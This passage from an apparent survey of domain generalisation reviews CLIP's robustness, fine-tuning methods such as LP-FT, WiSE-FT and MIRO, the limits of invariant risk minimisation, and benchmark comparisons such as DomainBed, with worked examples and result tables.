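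To test the effect of captions, the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags were recovered for 463,622 ImageNet training images, which already had class labels. The class name appeared in 94% of these texts. One network was trained on the images and captions with CLIP's method, and another, with the same image encoder, was trained on the images and class labels. Both had roughly the same effective robustness as ordinary ImageNet models, far less than the original CLIP. Starting the caption-trained network with the original CLIP's text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

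The next experiment kept the varied images and removed most of the language. Fang and colleagues took about 15 million captioned Flickr images from the YFCC collection, on which CLIP training produces robust models. They pretrained a network on the images alone using SimCLR, a method that matches altered copies of the same picture. To get labels, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept the 11% of images with exactly one match. After fine-tuning on these, the network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP training on all the images and captions gave 37.9% and 19.9%. In both cases, shifted accuracy was about 53% of ImageNet accuracy.

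The two remaining possible causes also made little difference. In more than a hundred trials with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and the rise was no larger than it would be if some of the predictions were random. Networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses had almost no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied images without labelling them by hand. The experiments are strong evidence that the choice of images matters more than the captions or the loss. The evidence that diversity is what matters about the images is weaker, because the experiments compare only a few collections and do not vary diversity on its own.

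### How fine-tuning distorts features

Most applications need some training on their own data, which can undo part of the robustness gained from broad pretraining. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet were less robust than zero-shot ones but still clearly more robust than models trained only on ImageNet.

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain the loss by comparing two ways to adapt a network. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, while linear probing freezes the features and trains only the last layer.

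A model with two inputs illustrates their argument. Suppose the correct answer is $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$, and pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, $x_1 + x_2$. The last layer only has to multiply this feature by a number $v$, whose correct value is 2. In every training example $x_2$ is zero, but in the new domain it varies.

Linear probing finds $v = 2$ from the training data, and the model is then correct everywhere. Full fine-tuning can also change the feature, which becomes $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$. It starts with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and an untrained last layer, say $v = 0$. The gradient for $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, so $b_2$ never moves. To fit the training data, the model needs only $v\,b_1 = 2$, and gradient descent reaches this by raising both numbers together. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends at $b_1 \approx 1.60$ and $v \approx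 1.25$. The model now predicts

$$\hat y = 2x_1 + 1.25\,x_2$$

It fits the training data perfectly but gives $x_2$ too little weight. Stopping early would not help, because $v$ climbs from 0 to 1.25 and never gets near 2.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. When the training inputs cover only some directions of the input space, full fine-tuning changes the features in those directions and leaves the rest unchanged, and no single last layer works well for both. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible relative to full fine-tuning's. But if the pretrained features are imperfect, full fine-tuning fits the training distribution better than linear probing, because it can correct the features for the training inputs.

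### Fitting the last layer first

In the example, the damage comes from starting with a bad last layer. If $v$ is already 2 when full fine-tuning begins, the training error is zero and the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing followed by full fine-tuning, or LP-FT. (ERM++ includes a short version of this.) They compared linear probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT on ten distribution shifts.

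| Method | Average in-distribution accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The difference was largest for models trained on sketches from DomainNet and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning reached 55.5% accuracy, linear probing 79.7% and LP-FT 80.7%. Full fine-tuning still trailed linear probing, with 61.3% against 67.1%, when the stopping point and learning rate were chosen on the OOD data itself.

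Kumar and colleagues also tested the limits of their explanation. On CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning beat linear probing by almost ten points. It also won by five points on a shift between kinds of animal when they used a weaker pretrained network. Both results fit their explanation, which applies only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large.

Their measurements of the features fit the linear theory less neatly. In the theory, features in directions absent from training do not move, but in a real network, full fine-tuning moved the features of OOD images almost as far as those of in-distribution images (0.0167 against 0.0188 on average). LP-FT moved both about a twentieth as far. The practical advice therefore has better support than the exact mechanism.

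### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues let fine-tuning change the network and then undo part of the change. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes a zero-shot model with parameters $\theta_0$ to get new parameters $\theta_1$, and then uses

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning changed only the last layer, the result is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. If it changed the whole network, the method probably works because the models share a starting point, as in DiWA.

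On the five ImageNet variants in the first table, WiSE-FT scored 4 to 6 points above earlier methods, and its accuracy on ImageNet was 1.6 points higher. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift. On six other shifts, this setting beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points, including 3.5 on satellite images and 6.2 on camera-trap pictures. It never lowered accuracy on the original distribution by more than 0.3 points.

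A fixed $\alpha$ is useful because ordinary fine-tuning is hard to tune for robustness. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in settings could greatly change accuracy on shifted data, and that accuracy on the original distribution did not show which settings were best. But the method needs a starting model that can already perform the task, as CLIP can through its text encoder. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to language models, to combine the varied answers of an early checkpoint with the accuracy of a later one.

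### Staying near the pretrained features or outputs

Another option is to limit how much the network changes during fine-tuning. *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2022) starts from an imagined model that works in every possible domain. Ideally, training would keep the network's features informative about that model's features. Nobody has such a model, so the paper's method, MIRO, uses the pretrained network instead.

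In practice, MIRO runs each training picture through both the current network and a frozen copy of the pretrained one. If $z_k$ and $z^0_k$ are the values of feature $k$ in the two networks, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}} + \lambda \sum_k \left[\log s_k^2 + \frac{(z^0_k - z_k)^2}{s_k^2}\right]$$

averaged over the training pictures. The penalty grows as a feature moves away from its pretrained value. Training also sets the variances $s_k^2$. A larger variance makes it cheaper for that feature to move, but the logarithm adds a cost, so the network can change the features that matter for the task and keep most of the others. MIRO applies the penalty at several depths in the network.

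On the five standard benchmarks, plain fine-tuning of a CLIP transformer averaged 61.1%, about three points below a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet. MIRO raised the CLIP result to 73.7%. It also raised the accuracy of SWAG, a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, from 68.0% to 74.1%, and adding SWAD's parameter averaging brought this to 77.3%. MIRO improved the ImageNet network by less than two points. This pattern supports the claim that networks with larger pretraining have more to lose from fine-tuning, though the networks also differed in architecture.

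Cha and colleagues tested their reasoning on PACS by comparing models with a reference network trained on all four styles, including the target. Plain fine-tuning of SWAG lowered the estimated information its features shared with those of the reference network, and MIRO gave the highest estimate.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) group such methods by what they keep close to the pretrained model. L2-SP constrains the parameters, MIRO the features, and CLIPood the outputs. CLIPood fine-tunes CLIP using relations between classes from the text encoder, such as the similarity of "dog" and "wolf". It also averages the parameters over the training run, with weights from a beta distribution, so the pretrained parameters still contribute to the final model.

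The lightest methods leave both CLIP encoders frozen. In *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adjust only one artificial word in the prompt, which stands for the picture's style. They first learn a varied set of style words from text alone. For each test picture, they pick the closest style word and refine it using altered copies of the picture. Because the encoders are frozen, their features cannot be distorted, but the method does use unlabelled pictures from the new domain, one at a time.

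Light adaptation is not always more robust. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods, from full fine-tuning to linear probing, on a transformer pretrained on 14 million labelled images. When the models were trained on one style of DomainNet and tested on the others, OOD accuracy closely tracked in-distribution accuracy, with no trade-off between them. This may be because the transformer's pretraining was narrower than CLIP's, so it had less robustness to lose.

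Li and colleagues found a trade-off for adversarial perturbations. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% after about 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy reached about 90%.

### Current models

CLIP's scores from 2021 are now well below the best. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) report results for recent networks with frozen features and a linear classifier trained on ImageNet. The first row repeats the 2021 CLIP result with the same kind of classifier, though details of the tests may differ.

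| Features | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 85.4% | 75.9% | 84.2% | 57.4% | 66.2% | 75.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 78.6% | 84.6% |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 80.2% | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 79.0% | 86.9% |
| Xray | 89.3% | 81.4% | 94.4% | 72.9% | 83.8% | 88.9% |

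The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on sketches has shrunk from 28 points to about 17. The newer networks are much larger than CLIP, and some of the improvement would be expected from their higher ImageNet accuracy alone.

DINOv3 learned from images without captions, yet it nearly matches SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which learned from captioned images. It also has the lowest error on ImageNet-C, at 19.6 against 30.0 for SigLIP 2. These results agree with Fang and colleagues' finding that robustness does not require language, although the networks differ in too many ways for this to be a controlled test. Training without captions does not guarantee robustness. Franca, which also learned without them, comes within a point of the 2021 CLIP on ImageNet but reaches only 49.5% on sketches and 56.5% on ImageNet-A.

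A model that scores well on these variants can still do poorly on other data. Meta, which developed Xray, also tested whether networks could match short videos with advertisements on similar subjects. The score is the probability that a matching pair ranks above a non-matching one, so guessing gives 50%. The smaller Perception Encoder scored 88.5% when matching advertisements with each other but 56.1% when matching Instagram videos with advertisements. An Xray model of similar size scored 90.2% and 67.0% on the same two tests.

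Mishra and colleagues attribute the difference to more varied training data, and Xray had learned from billions of Facebook and Instagram posts. But that version of Xray also used a large language model as its text encoder. In a separate comparison, a larger Xray with an ordinary text encoder scored 62.4% on the Instagram task, slightly below the largest Perception Encoder's 63.2%. Replacing the ordinary text encoder with the language model raised Xray's score to 67.0%, so the text side of training seems to have mattered on this task as well as the images.

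## The case that no method works for every shift

Every approach described so far does well in some tests and badly in others. Researchers who hold the fifth position expect this, because they think each method relies on an assumption about how domains differ and fails when that assumption is false.

### Why a method needs an assumption

If nothing links the test domain to the training domains, there is no reason to prefer any model to random guessing. For any possible test domain with two classes, there is another with the same inputs and every label swapped. A model that is right on 90% of the examples in one is right on 10% in the other, and the two accuracies add up to 100% however the model was trained. The training domains give no reason to expect one of these test domains more than the other.

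Colored MNIST has such a link, but the link is also an assumption. In the reversed domain, a model that uses only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time, and one that uses only colour is right 10% of the time. Another test domain could keep the colours reliable and reverse the relation between shape and label, so that the shape model would be right 25% of the time and the colour model 90%. The training data are compatible with both test domains. Favouring the shape model requires assuming that a relation that was constant in training will stay constant.

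*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) examines when this assumption is safe. A parameter $\theta$ describes each domain and determines the probabilities of inputs and labels. If these probabilities are merely continuous in $\theta$, even infinitely many training domains may not make the assumption safe. Kamath and colleagues construct a family with $\theta$ between 0 and 1 in which some predictors are invariant for every $\theta$ below ¼ but not for the whole family. If there are finitely many inputs and labels and the probabilities are analytic in $\theta$ (their values on any short interval determine them everywhere), two training domains are almost always enough.

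We cannot tell from the training data which kind of family the domains belong to. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) similarly argues that training data alone cannot identify which causal mechanisms will stay the same, but that under mild causal assumptions the data still narrow down the best prediction in a new domain.

### The two-bit example

Even when the right relation is invariant, a practical method may miss it. Kamath and colleagues show this with a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The bit $X_1$, which stands for the digit's shape, differs from the label with the same probability $\alpha$ in every domain. The bit $X_2$, which stands for colour, differs from the label with probability $\beta$, which varies between domains. Each domain is specified by the pair $(\alpha,\beta)$.

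Let the training domains be $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$. For squared error, the best invariant prediction is $0.8X_1$, because the average label is 0.8 when $X_1=1$ and −0.8 when $X_1=-1$. The full form of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) finds this rule. The practical version, IRMv1, penalises a model only if scaling all its predictions by a common factor would lower the loss in some domain.

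To see what this weaker test lets through, consider a model that outputs $a$ when both bits are $+1$, and $b$ when $X_1=+1$ and $X_2=-1$. For the opposite inputs, it outputs $-a$ and $-b$. The penalty in a domain is zero when

$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9-\beta)\,a + (\beta-0.1)\,b$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$. If they are equal at two values of $\beta$, the terms with and without $\beta$ must match separately:

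$$0.9a^2+0.1b^2 = 0.9a-0.1b, \qquad 0.8\,(a^2-b^2) = a-b$$

The equation on the right holds if $a=b$ or if $a+b=1.25$. If $a=b$, the other equation gives $a=b=0$ (the trivial model) or $a=b=0.8$ (the invariant rule). If $a+b=1.25$, it gives two more solutions, in which $a$ and $b$ are 0.956 and 0.294 in either order. With a very large penalty weight, practical IRM returns the solution with the lowest training loss. The table gives half the mean squared error.

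| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Loss at $\beta=0.2$ | Loss at $\beta=0.25$ | Loss at $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant rule | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM depends on colour even more than ordinary training does, because the gap between $a$ and $b$ is wider. Full IRM would reject this model. When $X_1=+1$ and $X_2=-1$, the average label is 0.38 in one training domain and 0.50 in the other, so no single prediction is best in both. The model's prediction of 0.29 is too low in both domains, but its prediction when the bits agree is slightly too high. These errors cancel when the penalty tests a common factor for all predictions.

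Adding training domains does not remove the false solutions, because a model that satisfies both equations has zero penalty at every $\beta$. More domains help only if they change which solution has the lowest loss. Kamath and colleagues calculate that practical IRM would learn the invariant rule only if the average $\beta$ in training were between 0.29 and 0.71. The equations have false solutions only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.146, so the problem did not appear in the original Colored MNIST, where $\alpha$ is 0.25.

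The three models have different losses only because they differ in confidence. All three output a number with the same sign as $X_1$, so as yes-or-no classifiers they are identical and 90% accurate in every domain. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these rates, practical IRM and ordinary training had about the same test loss. IRM's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed the digit and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

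A different penalty may avoid some of these problems. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a "reciprocal" version of the invariance condition. On one variant of Colored MNIST, training with it gave a test risk of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for practical IRM and 0.73 for ordinary training. The figure for each invariance method comes from the better of two optimisation procedures.

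But even a perfect test for invariance can leave a choice between several invariant predictors. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, two predictors are invariant across all domains. One has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, and the other has a loss of $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ ranges from −1/6 to 1/3. If $\theta$ is negative in every training domain, IRM chooses the second predictor, whose worst-case loss is higher.

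### The number of domains in the linear case

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask how many training domains IRM needs, given unlimited data from each. In their model, every input combines invariant features with $d_e$ environmental features, and only the environmental features' relation to the label varies between domains. Within each class, the features follow normal distributions. If the features combine linearly, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than $d_e$ domains, apart from degenerate cases. With $d_e$ domains or fewer, the IRM solution uses environmental features and has a lower training risk than the invariant predictor.

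Suppose, for example, that two environmental features both have variance 1. For an example with label $y$, their means are $2y$ and $y$ in one domain, and $y$ and $2y$ in the other. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both domains. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both, and the sum passes the invariance test. It would fail if the test included a third domain in which both means are $y$, because the mean of the sum there is only $2y$. No combination of the two features passes in all three domains.

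This requirement is milder than the one Arjovsky and colleagues proved. With five invariant and five environmental features, their condition requires eight domains, while Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that six are enough and five are too few. Images probably have far more than five environmental features, and a model trained on PACS has only three training domains. With so few domains, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy the IRM constraint and even have a lower training error than the invariant predictor.

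### A nonlinear model that satisfies the penalty

If the model can be nonlinear, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that it can almost satisfy the IRM penalty without being invariant elsewhere. They build such a model in three steps:

1. In the space of environmental features, draw a ball around the mean of each class in each training domain, large enough to hold nearly all of the data.
2. For inputs inside a ball, use only the invariant features.
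3. For inputs outside the balls, use all the features, as ordinary training would.

With 100 environmental features of variance 1, most points lie about 10 units from their mean. If each ball has a radius of about 14 units, at most four training examples in a million fall outside, by Rosenfeld and colleagues' bound. The model's behaviour on those few examples hardly affects the penalty and slightly lowers the training loss. But if the means in a new domain are far enough from all the training means, almost every new example falls outside the balls, and the model behaves like one from ordinary training. If the environmental features also have a strong enough reversed relation to the label, its error is about 97.5% or more.

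Similar results hold for several alternatives to IRM, including the variance penalty in V-REx. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that these methods would need training domains covering nearly the whole range of possible domains, in which case ordinary or worst-case training should do just as well.

This proves that a bad solution exists but does not show that gradient descent finds it. To find it, a network would have to learn a complicated boundary from very few examples. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction needs training domains that barely overlap, so that the model can in effect memorise where each one lies.

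Overlap removes that loophole, but other training objectives can fail even with it. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, study an objective that rewards a network for placing each class in its own compact part of the feature space. In their example, one binary feature always matches the label, and another differs from it in, say, at most 1% of training examples. A network that uses only the second, unreliable feature scores close to the best possible value and exactly satisfies an invariance condition that they add to the objective. If the unreliable feature is wrong 99% of the time in the test domain, so is the network, even though every possible test input can also occur in training. The reliable feature scores slightly higher, so a perfect optimiser of the original objective would choose it.

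### When IRM has an advantage

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) compare IRM with ordinary training for data that arise in different ways. They reach a more favourable conclusion about IRM for some kinds of data.

Under covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs changes, IRM and ordinary training approach the same solution as the data grow and need similar numbers of examples. They reach different solutions if a hidden cause affects both the background and the label, or if the label affects a feature, as it does the colour in Colored MNIST. In the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues study, ordinary training keeps using the spurious feature even with unlimited data, whereas IRM can get close to the right predictor.

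Their version of IRM allows a penalty of up to a small number $\epsilon$. Some slack is necessary because sampling noise disturbs exact invariance. For example, when Kamath and colleagues changed each error rate by at most 0.005 in the two-bit model with $\alpha=0.25$ and three training domains, the only solution left with a penalty of exactly zero was to predict zero every time.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM's distance from the right predictor is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, given a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Halving this bound means dividing $\epsilon$ by four, which takes sixteen times as many examples. The number of training domains required for the guarantee also grows like $n^p$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $p$ is the degree of the polynomial. Ten inputs and a degree of two require on the order of 100 domains.

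In tests on four versions of Colored MNIST, IRM did much better than ordinary training in the three where the colour depended on the label, on a hidden cause or on both. Neither method was clearly better in the fourth, a covariate shift in which the correlation came from how the examples were selected.

These results do not contradict those of Rosenfeld and colleagues, who allow almost any relation between features and inputs and assume no particular number of domains. They do give a developer reason to check how the label and the suspected spurious feature came to be correlated before choosing IRM. IRM may help less when people label the images by looking at them, as Arjovsky and colleagues also expected.

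### Results by type of shift

Experiments also suggest that the best method depends on the shift. Ye and colleagues, whose measures of diversity shift and correlation shift appeared earlier, compared ordinary training with 15 other methods on seven datasets. Four mainly have diversity shift (PACS, OfficeHome, the camera-trap pictures and the tumour slides), and three mainly have correlation shift (Colored MNIST, a modified CelebA, and NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles). The table shows some of the results, including those for MMD, which matches feature distributions across domains, and SagNet, which is designed to stop a network from relying on style.

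| Method | Average, diversity shift | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.5% | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| MMD | 69.7% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| SagNet | 70.4% | 30.5% | 85.8% | 69.8% |
| Group DRO | 68.9% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| V-REx | 70.0% | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |

For each dataset, Ye and colleagues gave a method +1 if its accuracy was above the error bar for ordinary training, −1 if it was below, and 0 otherwise. No method had a positive total for both kinds of shift. MMD and SagNet were ahead of ordinary training on diversity shift and behind it on correlation shift. V-REx and group DRO had the opposite pattern.

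These totals overstate the evidence for a neat division. V-REx and group DRO got their positive scores on correlation shift entirely from Colored MNIST, and on the more realistic CelebA and NICO they were within the error bars. On PACS, the error bar for ordinary training rounded to zero, so SagNet earned a point for being 0.1 percentage points more accurate. Ye and colleagues also chose the settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA on the test domain. The results still show that success on Colored MNIST poorly predicts success on other datasets, even those with the same kind of shift.

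The size of the network also matters. Ye and colleagues used a small one, ResNet-18, for every dataset except Colored MNIST. They expected a small network to make the differences between methods easier to see, and they cite *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020), which observed that larger models are generally more robust.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, made a broader comparison. They trained more than 85,000 models, using 19 methods on six datasets. They describe each image by attributes such as shape and colour, and assume that domains differ only in how often each combination of attributes occurs. A red heart, for instance, looks much the same in every domain. They then distinguish three shifts:

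- **Spurious correlation.** Two attributes go together in training but not in the test, as when most hearts in the training data are red.
- **Low-data drift.** Some values of an attribute are rare in training but common in the test.
- **Unseen data.** Some values never occur in training.

The same remedy cannot work equally well for all three shifts. Suppose a test set contains three shapes in three colours, with all nine combinations equally common. If red hearts make up 1% of the training data, a developer can give each one about eleven times its usual weight to match their share of the test set. If the training data contain nothing red, no weighting can help. The model must learn from other colours to ignore colour, or someone must produce red examples.

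For spurious correlations, learned augmentation helped most consistently. It uses an image-translation network called CycleGAN to change one attribute of a picture, such as its colour, and keep the rest. For low-data drift, pretraining on ImageNet helped most consistently, while learned augmentation and most domain-generalisation methods gave smaller gains. Wiles and colleagues found that the best method still varied between datasets and attributes and was hard to predict.

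Wiles and colleagues also concluded that the field had made progress over ordinary training, unlike Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The disagreement comes partly from the baseline, because Wiles and colleagues count ImageNet pretraining as a method under test, while in many other comparisons ordinary training already starts from pretrained weights.

### Domains with different right answers

All the methods above look for one predictor that works in every domain. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) study cases where no such predictor exists because the best answer for the same input changes with the domain. They call this posterior drift (a form of concept shift). It is common when people label text, since one reader may find a sentence offensive and another may not.

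The remedy they propose is to give the model some information $M$ about the domain, such as the age of the person whose label it has to predict. Let $R_{\mathrm{pool}}$ be the lowest possible error rate for a model that sees only the input, and $R_{\mathrm{DI}}$ the lowest for a domain-informed model, which also sees $M$. The corresponding best classifiers are $f_{\mathrm{pool}}$ and $f_{\mathrm{DI}}$. Zhu and colleagues prove that

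$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbb{1}\{f_{\mathrm{pool}}\neq f_{\mathrm{DI}}\}\big] \le R_{\mathrm{pool}}-R_{\mathrm{DI}} \le \Pr\big(f_{\mathrm{pool}}\neq f_{\mathrm{DI}}\big)$$

where the margin $\gamma$ is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, given $X$ and $M$. Suppose half the readers are old and half are young, and that 90% of the old readers call a certain sentence positive and 90% of the young ones call it negative. A model that sees only the sentence is wrong half the time. One that also knows the reader's age is wrong 10% of the time. The margin is 0.8 and the two models disagree for half the readers, so the theorem puts the gain between 40 and 50 points. The actual gain is 40.

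In an experiment on sentences labelled by many annotators, ordinary training reached 49.1% accuracy, and IRM, group DRO and CORAL did no better. Accuracy rose to 90.5% when the input also contained the annotator's demographic profile, which included details such as age and the region where they grew up. The gain was smaller on Amazon reviews, where the model had to predict the star rating of a review by an unfamiliar reviewer. Adding 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings, raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%.

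On PACS, one classifier can be right for all four styles, because a dog has the same label in a photograph as in a sketch. In that case, the theory predicts that a flexible enough model gains nothing from knowing the domain. A large CLIP model was 98.6% accurate with or without a description of the style. Zhu and colleagues think this is why ordinary training is hard to beat on such datasets. Their own method needs information about the new domain that standard domain generalisation does not provide.

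### What guarantees assume

A guarantee for unseen domains requires an assumption about how they relate to the training domains. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that the training domains are a random sample from a known family. They define the domain shattering dimension, which determines how many domains a developer must sample for a model to do reasonably well across the family.

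Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, claims a guarantee for small samples with strong regularisation. The bound on the difference between the average loss in the test domains and the average training loss is

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2EN}} + 2\sqrt{2}\,M\,\bar d$$

Here $\beta$ measures how much the training loss can change when new data replace one training domain. There are $E$ training domains with $N$ examples each, the loss is at most $M$, and $\bar d$ is the average distance between training and test domains. The bound is meant to hold with probability $1-\delta$.

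The sampling term on the left is wrong as stated. Consider 100 tosses of a fair coin, each treated as a domain with one example. Replacing one toss changes the share of heads by at most 0.01, so $\beta=0.01$. The theorem behind the bound then implies that the probability of 55 or more heads is at most $e^{-5000}$, but the true probability is about 18%.

The distance term does not depend on that theorem, and neither regularisation nor more training data from the same domains reduces it. Zheng acknowledges that nothing can be done about it without access to the test domains. The distance can be as large as 0.83. Once the average distance exceeds about 0.35, the term is larger than $M$, so the bound allows any loss.

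## Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

Guarantees for unseen domains rest on assumptions that developers can rarely check in advance, so researchers compare methods by experiment. Papers that propose a new method usually report a clear lead over ordinary training (ERM), but the size of the lead depends on how good the baseline is. For example, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists accuracies on PACS of 85.5% for Fishr and 83.8% for ordinary training, a lead of 1.7 points. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists both at 85.5%, though the two papers' set-ups may differ in detail.

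### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods under the same conditions. Its first version covered nine algorithms. The version published in 2021 covers fourteen, including ordinary training, and they trained 58,000 networks for it.

Two of its seven datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, contain digits. Each domain in Rotated MNIST has digits turned by a different angle. On the other five datasets (PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, DomainNet and the camera-trap pictures), every algorithm starts from the same ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights and uses the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

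Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz first compared ordinary training, their baseline, with published results on four of the datasets. It averaged 81.9%, against an average of 81.6% for the best published competitor on each dataset. On PACS, however, a method called RSC had a published accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training. When they ran RSC in DomainBed, it reached 85.2%.

They then ran all fourteen algorithms with each of the three rules for choosing settings described in the first section. The table gives some of the algorithms' average accuracy over the seven datasets.

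| Method | Settings chosen on held-back training data | On a left-out training domain | On the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| SagNet | 67.2% | 63.6% | 68.7% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| MMD | 63.3% | 60.7% | 66.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no competitor beats ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever rule is used, but in their own results CORAL leads by 1.8 points under the second rule. They found no statistically significant improvement over ordinary training, although with only three repetitions of the study, a test could easily miss a real gain of a point or two.

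The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Using a ResNet-50 instead of the smaller ResNet-18 raised the average for ordinary training by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead under the first rule. Some earlier papers had used the smaller network, which partly explains why the new baseline did so well against them. Many competing methods can also behave like ordinary training if the search sets their penalty close to zero, so we should expect near-ties.

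### Choosing settings without seeing the test domain

Choosing settings on held-back training data assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains (see the first section). When it does not, the settings that perform best on the held-back data can be the wrong ones for the new domain.

The data used to choose settings greatly affected accuracy on Colored MNIST. With settings chosen on held-back training data, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) averaged 52.0% over the three domains and ordinary training 51.5%. With settings chosen on the test domain, they reached 67.7% and 57.8%. The search had therefore found good settings for IRM, but results on the training data did not reveal which ones they were. Choosing settings on the test domain also raised ordinary training's accuracy on the camera-trap pictures from 46.1% to 53.0%.

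Peeking can make one method look better than another even when the two are equally good. Suppose both methods have the same mean accuracy on the hidden domain, and accuracy varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 20 runs will be about 3.7 points above the mean, and the best of 5 will be about 2.3 points above it. A researcher who tries 20 settings for a new method and 5 for the baseline, and reports the best test result for each, will therefore see the new method lead by about 1.4 points on average.

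Yu and colleagues point out that information about the test data can leak even under DomainBed's rules, because researchers can narrow the range of settings after seeing test results. They suggest testing one trained model on several domains, since settings that happen to suit one domain are less likely to suit all of them. They tried this on NICO++, a set of photographs whose domains differ in background. In one group of three test domains, choosing settings on the test data raised accuracy by 1.26 points when each domain had its own settings, and by 0.72 points when all three shared them.

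Pretraining may also leak information about the test domains, because ImageNet contains labelled photographs much like those in some of them. Yu and colleagues therefore reran ten algorithms from weights pretrained with MoCo, which does not use labels. The table gives average accuracy on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, NICO++ and DomainNet.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | ResNet-50, no labels | Vision transformer, no labels |
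|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| SWAD | 72.9% | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| CORAL | 70.9% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| RSC | 69.0% | 67.9% | 72.0% |
| Fishr | 70.2% | 65.4% | 71.8% |

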